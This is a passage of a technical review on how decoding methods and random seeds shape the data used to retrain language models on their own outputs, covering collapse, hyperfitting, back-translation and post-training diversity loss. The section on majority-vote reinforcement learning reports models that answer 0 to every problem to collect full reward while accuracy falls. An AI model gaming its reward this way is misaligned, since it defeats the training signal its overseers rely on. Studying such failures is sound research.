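A token with probability 0.1 and a draw of 0.05 appears in 64% of the outputs. If the next model learns this share exactly and the same draw is used again, the token appears in 97% of the outputs, and a generation later in 99.9%. With a draw of 0.5, it appears in only 1% of the outputs and then disappears. A repeated draw pushes the token in the same direction in every generation. New draws would sometimes favour the token and sometimes work against it, and the average of $w_x(p)$ over all draws is exactly $p$.

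Liu and Han tested this with eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs at temperature 1 with *p* = 0.95. A filter selected 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. With two of the models, they compared four ways of setting the seeds. The table shows the share of unique four-word sequences in the original model's outputs and after three generations.

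| Draws shared by all prompts | Draws repeated every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the same random draws were shared across prompts and repeated in every generation. If each prompt has its own draws, they favor a given word in some prompts and disfavor it in others, so its overall share hardly changes even when the draws are repeated. If the shared draws change every generation, they favor different words each time, but this only slows the loss. In two of three longer runs with new shared draws each generation, one phrase had spread to 15% and 30% of the texts, respectively, by the eighth generation.

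The error is detectable only by comparing outputs across prompts, because before any retraining each output on its own is an exact sample from the model. In the first outputs of five of the models, 6% to 9% of the texts opened with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% when each prompt had its own seed.

After three generations, the model itself was also damaged. Liu and Han generated new texts from the last StableLM-2-1.6B model in the loop with repeated draws, this time giving each prompt its own seed. The share of unique sequences recovered to 0.82, but a phrase that had filled every earlier text still appeared in 46% of the new ones. The rapid loss did not occur at temperature 0.7, but they tested that temperature with only two models.

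The same pattern occurs in published research. In *Collapse or Thrive* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues retrained Google's Gemma-2-27B on its own outputs. Their script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time with one shared seed. Liu and Han found that in the data Kazdan's team released for one round, three quarters of the texts occurred between 54 and 60 times each. Liu and Han did not test how this repetition affected the study's conclusions.

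Srivastava used new draws in every generation, so repeated draws can't explain the losses in the experiments on truncation. Separate seeds didn't stop all decline in Liu and Han's experiment either. Five of the eight models changed slowly. Over three generations, perplexity rose by a third in the least affected of these and about doubled in the most affected. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, filled 93% of its texts with long runs of symbols, although nearly all of its four-word sequences were still unique.

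## When the most probable output makes stable training data

Argmax decoding doesn't always distort the training data it produces. A classifier that fits its training set exactly, including the mislabelled examples, can reproduce the proportions of the labels even though it outputs only its top choice. Argmax labels are also fairly safe when the input leaves little doubt about the answer and the model's first choice is usually right. When many outputs are acceptable, however, training on varied text has mostly produced better models than training on the most probable text.

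### Classifiers that reproduce the shares of their labels

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes, as animals or objects. Before training, they relabeled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained the network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones.

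The network classified about 30% of the cats in new images as objects and treated other animals largely as before. It did this even though it used argmax decoding and the labels didn't identify which animals were cats. Classifying every cat as an animal would have been most accurate, because that label has a probability of 70%. In a related test, the researchers varied the share of wrong labels in one class from 0% to 100%, and the share of wrong outputs rose roughly in step. With argmax decoding from the true probabilities, the share of wrong outputs would have jumped from 0% to 100% when the share of wrong labels reached 50%.

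A network that fits every label exactly gives nearly all the probability for each training image to one label, even when chance decided that label. For a new image, its top choice probably depends on small resemblances to particular training images. The training data then already contains the randomness that sampling would add during decoding.

One example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. In the nurse example, that training image is labelled "nurse" two thirds of the time, so the share of nurses stays near 67%. Accuracy is also the same as with sampling.

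Voting does not preserve the label shares. If each new picture takes the most common label among the five most similar pictures, 79% are labeled "nurse", and with 25 pictures, 96% are. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, also fail to reproduce the shares. Their explanation is that each model acts like one sample, and the most common of many samples is the mode.

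### From distinguishable features to calibration

A model can only preserve label shares within groups that it can recognise. When Nakkiran and Bansal repeated the cat experiment with a simpler network that confuses cats with dogs, the result disappeared. They therefore define which groups count. Let $L$ divide the inputs into groups, such as the ten image classes. $L$ is a distinguishable feature with error $\varepsilon$ if a model of the same type, trained on $n$ examples labelled by group, assigns a new input to the right group with high probability:

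$$\Pr\big[f_L(x) = L(x)\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon .$$

This training on groups is only a test of what the model type can learn. The conjecture concerns a model $f$ trained on the ordinary labels $y$. For natural data and models that fit their training set exactly, it states that

$$(L(x), f(x)) \approx_\varepsilon (L(x), y),$$

where $\approx_\varepsilon$ means a total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$. AlexNet, an early image classifier, illustrates the idea. It named the right class for only 56.5% of images from 1,000 classes, but it recognised 98.4% of dogs as dogs. Terriers made up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet called 20.9% of the dogs terriers, though not always the right ones.

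The conjecture has been proved for the nearest-neighbour classifier, assuming that the training example nearest to a random new input is distributed almost like a random input, within a distance $\eta$.

1. The group and label of this neighbour then have almost the same joint distribution as in the data, within $\eta$.
2. Since $L$ is distinguishable, the new input belongs to the same group as its neighbour with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
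3. Replacing the neighbour's group with that of the new input therefore changes the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$, and the total distance is at most $\varepsilon + \eta$.

For neural networks the evidence is experimental, and Nakkiran and Bansal don't know exactly which data and models the conjecture covers.

Taori and Hashimoto derive consistent calibration from it. Suppose the statistic depends on the input only through the group, so that $\phi(x, y) = T(L(x), y)$ with values between 0 and 1. Its average can then differ between the data and the outputs by no more than the total variation distance:

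$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[T(L(x), y)] - \mathbb{E}[T(L(x), f(x))]\,\big| \le \varepsilon .$$

This is consistent calibration with $\delta = \varepsilon$. Whether $L$ is distinguishable depends only on the inputs, whose distribution stays fixed in their loop, so the property holds in every round. They use this to explain why the share of "dog" labels hardly drifted in their CIFAR loop.

The classifier that raised women's share from 70% to 90% also used argmax, so the conjecture can't apply to every classifier in use. Taori and Hashimoto chose the classifier's training settings based on its scores on held-out pictures, which doesn't ensure that it fits the training labels exactly.

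An exactly fitted classifier produces labels in the right proportions but is far too confident about individual images. The ideal nurse model has nearly the opposite problem, since its confidence is right but its argmax outputs contain no doctors. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) proves that a stronger form of distributional generalization would make confidence about as well calibrated on new inputs as on the training set. A network can't have this property if it is certain and always right on its training set but certain and sometimes wrong on new images.

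### Overfitting GPT-2 on purpose

Language models usually don't fit their training data exactly, because developers stop training before performance on new text gets worse. Taori and Hashimoto tested whether overfitting would stabilise beam search. They repeated their retraining loop with GPT-2 small, but trained each model for five passes through the data instead of one, at ten times the learning rate.

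| | Beam search, ordinary training | Beam search, overfitted | Nucleus sampling, ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks, first model | 2.5 | about 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Quotation marks, after 13 rounds | 5.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Test perplexity, first model | 32 | 599 | 32 |
| Five-word sequences found in the training data | 11% | 25% | 2% |

When the model was overfitted, beam search added only about 0.2 quotation marks over 13 rounds, similar to nucleus sampling. Beam search added 3.2 under ordinary training. Overfitting also moved beam search's toxicity closer to the values under nucleus sampling. Copying explains at most part of the result, since three quarters of the five-word sequences were new.

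The experiment supports the practical prediction that argmax outputs can become more stable when a model fits its data more closely. It doesn't establish the conjecture for language models, partly because the fit was still far from exact. The overfitted model's training loss was 0.4, or a typical probability of 0.67 for each correct token, up from 0.03.

The statistic is also narrow, because it doesn't measure faults that add no quotation marks. One of the overfitted model's sample outputs repeats "and the Mavericks win" until it reaches the token limit. Three others, for unrelated prompts, contain the same copyright notice from a Florida television station.

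A closer test would copy the design of the cat experiment. Researchers could give 30% of the training prompts on one recognisable subject a marked ending, overfit the model, and count how often beam search produces that ending for new prompts on the subject. The conjecture predicts about 30%, whereas taking the argmax of well-learned probabilities would almost never produce the ending.

### Hyperfitting

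Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found the same reduction in repetition in much larger models, without a retraining loop. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, they trained language models for 20 passes on only 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was almost zero, which they call hyperfitting. The models then continued news, encyclopedia and fiction texts by greedy decoding, and people compared the continuations with the human originals. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with texts of 256 tokens including the prompt.

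| Source of the continuation | Rated at least as good as the original | Distinct tokens in the last 96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 25.6% | 34.5% |
| Nucleus sampling, *p* = 0.9, temperature 0.7 | 38.5% | 57.0% |
| Greedy decoding after hyperfitting | 42.9% | 62.6% |
| Human text | – | 73.8% |

Perplexity on the human texts rose from 13 to 103, because the hyperfitted model assigned its most probable token an average probability of 74%, up from 48%, and that token was often wrong. Memorisation doesn't explain the better ratings. Fewer than 2% of the generated texts shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, and preventing such copying only lowered the share of good ratings to 41.2%.

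Carlsson and colleagues suggest that training to a very low loss makes a model rank an acceptable token first, which ordinary training doesn't require. They call this top-rank encouragement. The data alone don't determine which token comes first, since models trained on the same passages in a different order had different top tokens about 30% of the time.

*Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that hyperfitting does more than make the model more confident, which a low temperature also does. The test used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. At a temperature of 0.59, the original model was as confident as the hyperfitted one, but 60% of its word pairs were repeats, compared with 14% after hyperfitting. This is expected, because temperature never changes which token ranks first.

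About 61% of the retrained model's top choices had also been the original model's first choice, 26% had ranked second to tenth, and 13% had ranked lower. Which tokens move up depends on context. When the researchers gave a fixed bonus to the 500 tokens that had gained most, repetition increased instead of falling. They trace the change mainly to the last layer of the network, and training small add-on modules in only the last five layers reduced repeated word pairs in TinyLlama from 59% to 35%.

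These results fit the explanation that repetition is often the most probable continuation because the alternatives split the remaining probability among themselves. Repetition loses this advantage when the model concentrates probability on one alternative, even if the choice is partly arbitrary. If these choices also varied across prompts in the right proportions, greedy outputs would preserve the statistics of the data, but neither study tested this.

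Hyperfitting doesn't always reduce repetition much, either. Hyperfitting all of Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced the share of repeated word pairs only from 66% to 65%, while using the add-on modules reduced it to 21%. No one seems to have run a retraining loop with hyperfitted models of this size, so the evidence for stability over many rounds still comes from GPT-2.

### When the input nearly fixes the answer

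Argmax labels need no overfitting if they are usually right. For any statistic with values between 0 and 1, an output can change the average only where the statistic differs between the output and the label in the data. The calibration error therefore can't exceed the share of inputs where this happens:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(x, f(x))]\,\big| \le \Pr\big[\phi(x, y) \ne \phi(x, f(x))\big] .$$

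A classifier that is right 98% of the time can't shift the share of any label by more than 2 percentage points. Low error is sufficient to keep these shares stable but not necessary, as AlexNet's terriers show. Machine translations rarely match the human versions word for word, but they only have to agree on the property being measured, such as whether a sentence is a question.

In self-training, a model labels new inputs with its most probable outputs, and developers train the next model on those labels. Taori and Hashimoto note that self-training usually improves overall accuracy but can benefit some groups more than others. Unlike the loop they study, self-training normally starts from a fixed pool of inputs and keeps only some of the model's labels.

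Beam search suits speech recognition because a clear recording leaves little choice of words. Developers can train on beam search transcripts of unlabelled recordings with little risk of distorting word frequencies, though unclear passages remain a problem. Translation leaves more choice, but Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues still found that beam search outputs were generally the better training data when they used only one translation per sentence.

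### Reasoning models trained on their majority answers

Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, and reasoning models can train on their own most common one. *CoRE* (2026) describes the standard procedure, test-time reinforcement learning:

1. The model samples several solutions to a question that has no known answer.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
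3. Solutions that end in this answer receive a reward of 1 and all others 0, and training makes the rewarded solutions more probable.

The model samples its reasoning, and only the answer is chosen by argmax. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when the reward is based on an answer chosen this way, the probability of the initially most probable answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

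Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 for 70% of the questions and 0.4 for the rest, where one wrong answer has the remaining 0.6. At first, a single sampled answer is right 54% of the time. After training, sampled answers are always right for the 70% of questions where the right answer was more probable and never right for the others, so accuracy rises to 70%. If the proportions were reversed, accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%.

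The gains can be larger than this calculation predicts, since it treats each question separately. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) found that training on the majority answers to a test set also made the majority answers more accurate. On the benchmarks reported in *Co-rewarding* (2025), models trained on majority answers scored at most 7 points below those trained on true answers, and sometimes scored higher. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) likewise argues that rewards from majority votes track those from verified answers.

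Longer training often reverses the gains. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy collapse after more than two passes over a set of 12,000 mathematics problems. In such collapses, the reward jumped as accuracy fell, because the models had started to give the same answer regardless of whether it was right. *Co-rewarding* reports sharp declines with three Qwen models.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) shows an extreme example. After 846 training steps on science questions, a model gave 0 as its final answer to unrelated problems, including one where it had just correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar. Since all its answers agreed on 0, they all received the full reward.

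Failure is more likely on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often as difficulty increases. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model's majority answer was almost always wrong on a difficult contest. Agreement among its answers rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Sampling 64 solutions per question instead of 16 makes training steadier, but it only identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, whether or not that answer is correct.

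Agreement also grows too fast when a model is trained on majority answers. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose much faster under this training than under training on true answers.

Weak majorities are a particular problem because the usual training method gives each rewarded solution more weight when fewer solutions receive the reward. If a share $f$ of the solutions receives it, each of them has a weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 3 when 10% of the solutions agree and 0.33 when 90% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if the answers are strongly concentrated and the leading one is well ahead of the next. This should help early in training, but it can't detect a model that answers 0 to everything, because that model's answers are perfectly concentrated. Detecting this requires an outside check, such as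 the tool-based verification in the paper on wrong majorities.

### Back-translation favours varied text

Translation also provides the best-known evidence against training on a model's most probable outputs. Developers can use back-translation to improve, for example, an English–German system when they have plenty of German text without translations. A German–English system translates the text into English, and the English–German system then trains on the pairs, with the machine-written English as input and the human-written German as the output it learns to produce.

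Beam search was the usual method for generating these inputs. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov and colleagues (2018) argued that beam search makes them too regular to cover the variety of real sentences. They compared it with sampling and with a noised version of beam search, in which they deleted each output word with a probability of 0.1, replaced words with a filler at the same rate, and moved words by up to three positions. Sampled and noised sentences trained better systems than plain beam search outputs, except when little data was available.

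Adding noise has worked, which shows that variety can help even when it makes text less natural, so resemblance to human sentences isn't the whole explanation. *DiDi's Machine Translation System for WMT2020* (2020) describes a variant that adds noise to the sentences before translating them with beam search.

The exception for scarce data makes sense because a weak system produces poor samples. *Exploring Diversity in Back Translation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2022) gives several English translations of an Icelandic sentence about Germans planning a large state. Three beam search outputs differ by only a word or two. The pure samples contain words that don't exist, and one is about British commanders in France. Nucleus samples contain only real words but still lose part of the meaning.

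With more data, moderate randomness can also work better than unrestricted sampling. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that sampling from the 50 best translations outperformed beam search for German and English. Excluding improbable words improved on unrestricted sampling, and so did training the generating system without label smoothing.

Back-translation experiments measure how useful the generated text is for training, not whether its statistics drift over many rounds. The systems for the two translation directions can repeatedly create training data for each other, forming a loop. But each system is still trained to produce human-written text, which should limit the drift that comes from a model imitating its own writing.

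### Temperature and synthetic reasoning

*CoT-Factory* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from variety when the next model learns to produce the machine-written text. The experiment started from records of AI agents carrying out computer tasks, which contained the agents' actions but not their reasoning. One model wrote reasoning to fit each recorded action, a quality check removed faulty passages, and a student model trained on the result. The table shows the student's average success rate on 50 tasks, each attempted three times.

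| Temperature for writing the reasoning | Student's success rate | Steps with accepted reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 18.7% | 67.3% |
| 0.3 | 31.3% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 32.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.7 | 36.7% | 99.2% |
| 1.0 | 38.0% | 99.8% |

The result for greedy decoding exaggerates the value of variety. The system could try up to eight times to write acceptable reasoning, but greedy decoding repeats the same text on every attempt, so for about a third of the steps the student had no reasoning to learn from.

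Comparing temperatures 0.3 and 1.0 avoids this problem, because nearly all steps had accepted reasoning at both. The difference of 6.7 points is ten more successes in 150 attempts, which could partly be chance, but the success rate rose with each increase in temperature between the two. Zhu and colleagues conclude that there are several valid ways to reason towards an action and that the student sees only a few of them when the data is sampled at low temperatures. The experiment covers a single round of training, so it doesn't show how the effect would develop over repeated rounds.

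### Which conditions make argmax labels safe

The best-supported condition for stability is that the input nearly determines the statistic and the model's most probable output gets it right. Developers can check this by comparing the most probable outputs with human labels on new inputs, separately for each group they care about. They need to repeat the check with human labels in later rounds, because agreement with the model's own earlier labels would rise even if those labels were wrong.

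Even a small error can accumulate, so the loop also needs fresh human data in every round.

Fitting the training data exactly may make argmax safe even when the answer is uncertain, if the statistic depends on groups the model can recognise. The evidence is good for image classifiers but still thin for text. Overfitting GPT-2 also made its predictions much worse and increased copying, so sampling remains the simpler choice for open-ended writing.

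## When the model's own distribution is already narrow

Sampling keeps outputs close to the model's distribution, which helps preserve human statistics only if the model has learned the human distribution. Today's assistants are first trained to predict text, then post-trained on example answers, human preferences and automatic rewards. Post-training favours highly rated answers over common ones and can leave a single answer with nearly all the probability. Sampling and argmax decoding then produce almost the same outputs.

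Suppose 50% of people give one answer to a question, 30% a second and 20% a third, and an assistant gives the first answer a probability of 0.98. Sampling returns that answer 98% of the time, and argmax decoding always returns it. The consistent calibration error is 0.48 for sampling and 0.50 for argmax. If developers add 4,000 of these outputs and 1,000 new human answers to a dataset of 20,000 human answers, the first answer's share of the data rises from 50% to 57.7% with sampling and 58.0% with argmax.

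Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times, at temperature 1, to pick one of three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It picked the 50% option 98% of the time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. Getting a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17 for some targets, but the highest setting available was 2. Because following stated probabilities is an unusual task, we can't infer from this result how far ordinary answers are from human ones.

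### How post-training concentrates probability

A common form of preference training maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the base model, the model before post-training. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's distribution and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If two answers are equally probable in the base model and their rewards differ by $4\beta$, training shifts the odds to $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, in favor of the better-rated answer, which ends up with 98% of their combined probability. When the penalty is weak, $\beta$ is small, so even a tiny difference in reward can have this effect. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that a slight majority among the people who rate answers can create such a difference.

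Answers of equal quality can also drift apart. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer typical text, and model this by adding $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to the reward. Among equally good answers, the solution is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta},$$

which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With $\alpha = 4\beta$, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12. Because this change is in the model itself, sampling at temperature 1 reproduces it. In 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.6. This supports the direction of the bias but doesn't fix the exponent, since they used probabilities per token and $\beta$ depends on the training run.

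Dierking and colleagues tested the effect of one-sided training on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, using everyday questions on which cultural values conflict. With supervised training, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, even on topics absent from training. They also became worse at taking the other side when told to, so prompting can't always recover answers that training has suppressed.

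Preference training isn't the only cause. Mistral-7B's post-training reportedly used only supervised examples, yet Jang and colleagues found that it more than doubled the model's average distance from the requested distributions, from 0.20 to 0.45. Training another model further on code caused no such increase.

### How much variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, at temperature 0.6 and *p* = 0.95, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained.

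| Version | After supervised training | After preference training | After reward training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reward training. Think's first stage was supervised training on 2.3 million reasoning texts written by only two other models, which resembles one round of retraining on machine-written text. Instruct started from the model produced by that stage and then trained on outputs from more models, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This suggests that narrow training data caused much of the loss, although the additional training itself may also have helped restore variety.

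Some of the loss of variety is desirable, because post-training removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the decline remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions. In creative writing, variety of meaning fell by 63% in both Think and Instruct, while an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's vocabulary became more varied, so counting distinct words would have missed the loss.

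Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Post-training usually reduced it by a factor of two to five, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. They then tested how much decoding settings affected accuracy on science and mathematics questions.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, *p* = 0.9 | Temperature 1, no truncation |
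| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, post-trained | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 63.0% | 50.5% |

Decoding hardly mattered for the large post-trained model, but the small one still lost a fifth of its accuracy. Sampling and argmax nearly coincide when a model has settled on one short answer or one idea, but sampled texts can still differ widely in wording, because even a branching factor of 1.2 per token leaves about 80 million effective possibilities for a text of 100 tokens.

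### How similar different assistants are

If several assistants favour the same answers, mixing their outputs restores little variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 1 and *p* = 0.9. Responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

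Responses to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Using responses from the original study, they found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

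They also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 more recent models, and 80.5% of them mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither team measured how often they do so today, so we don't know how much the models amplify the comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of the submissions were machine-written.

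Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, calculated how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. In the three-answer example above, the ratio is 0.96/0.38, or 2.5. On three large opinion surveys, three of four small post-trained models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming tasks the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' answers varied more than people's.

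Training on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that if $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ are the matching rates for people and the model, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)},$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse the model predicts human answers than the true distribution would. A model that fits human answers closely can't be much too narrow. The same bound holds for any source of training data, so a model that closely fits an assistant's narrow outputs will be narrow too.

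### Getting variety back

Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, is to ask an assistant for several answers together with their probabilities. An assistant asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke, but its most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set of answers. They tested this on poems with Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised training and 10.8% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30%.

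Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers. People rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 out of 4 when they were requested one at a time, 2.93 when they were requested as a list, and 3.01 when the list included probabilities, though the probabilities helped more for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's first 100 answers to simple questions covered 93% of the valid answers when the prompt asked for all of them, and 87% when it also asked for probabilities.

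Rewording a request can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among responses the researchers could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase.

Another option is to change the training. Dierking and colleagues propose an objective that maximises reward while keeping the share of each viewpoint close to a target the developer sets. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good answers when selecting training data. Developers could also generate text with the base model, but the quality would be lower. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports a test in which the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times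 as diverse as the post-trained version, which scored 5.95 times as high on quality.

### How developers generate training data now

Recent studies use several decoding settings, often within one procedure. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model writes a draft by greedy decoding and then an improved version at temperature 0.6 and *p* = 0.9, which becomes training data. In another procedure from the same paper, the model generates answers at temperature 0.7 and grades them by greedy decoding. Proskurina and colleagues chose *p* = 0.9 for their biographies because it best combined similarity to human text with a varied vocabulary.

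Prompts matter too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends verbalized sampling for collecting training data. It also advises developers to check whether the entropy of responses, the share of unique word sequences and the spread of rewards fall together. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of prompts by having GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write sets of 1,000 mathematics questions. A third model solved them, and three smaller models trained on the results.

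| How the questions were requested | Average accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| No training on these questions | 32.8% |
| One at a time | 30.6% |
| Several at once | 34.3% |
| Several at once, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| With probabilities, over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on questions requested one at a time made the models worse on average. The experiment covers only one round, so the advantage of varied questions across repeated rounds is an inference.

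Keeping human text in the training data and using several sources also help protect the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls continued use of real human data the standard protection against collapse and warns that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile.

Beam search is now used mainly in translation and speech recognition, so argmax decoding with assistants usually means greedy decoding, as in the drafts and grades above.

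### What retraining loops have measured

Proskurina and colleagues' study of gender bias did repeatedly retrain a model on its own outputs, but it used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small base model. In the runs described earlier, each round continued training the latest model. They also ran a version in which every round restarted from the same earlier model, so errors could carry forward only through the generated text. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the measured gap between women and men rose from 13.2 to 18.9 over five rounds, while accuracy rose slightly from 80.1% to 81.8%. This is clearer evidence of growing bias than the corresponding run with continued training, where accuracy fell.

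When the model instead continued the openings of human biographies, the gap jumped to 17.5 in the first round and ended at 17.9, so most of the increase didn't need repeated feedback. Some effects were stronger when the same model was trained continuously than when training restarted each round. On a separate test of social bias, the score rose from 0.51 to 1.02 with continued training, but with restarts it peaked at 0.76 in the third round and ended at 0.66. In the continued runs, the model increasingly failed to recognise male nurses and female professors. The model's preference for stereotyped sentences, however, showed no steady trend in either version.

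Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, studied loops closer to how assistants are trained, in which models repeatedly learn from synthetic instructions and answers. Skills that were already strong improved while weak ones got worse, so average performance can hide the damage. Generating new data around a model's failures and selecting that data by the model's uncertainty gave steadier improvement than other methods.

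The experiments comparing beam search with sampling used models trained to imitate text, and Liu and Han also started their 2026 loops from base models. The claim that sampling from an assistant would cause nearly as much drift as argmax is therefore an inference from single-round measurements. Drift could also be faster than predicted from those measurements if developers repeat preference training in every generation. With $\alpha = 4\beta$ and no human data, odds of 1.5 to 1 between two equally good answers would grow to about 8 to 1 after one round and 25,000 to 1 after two, even with pure sampling.
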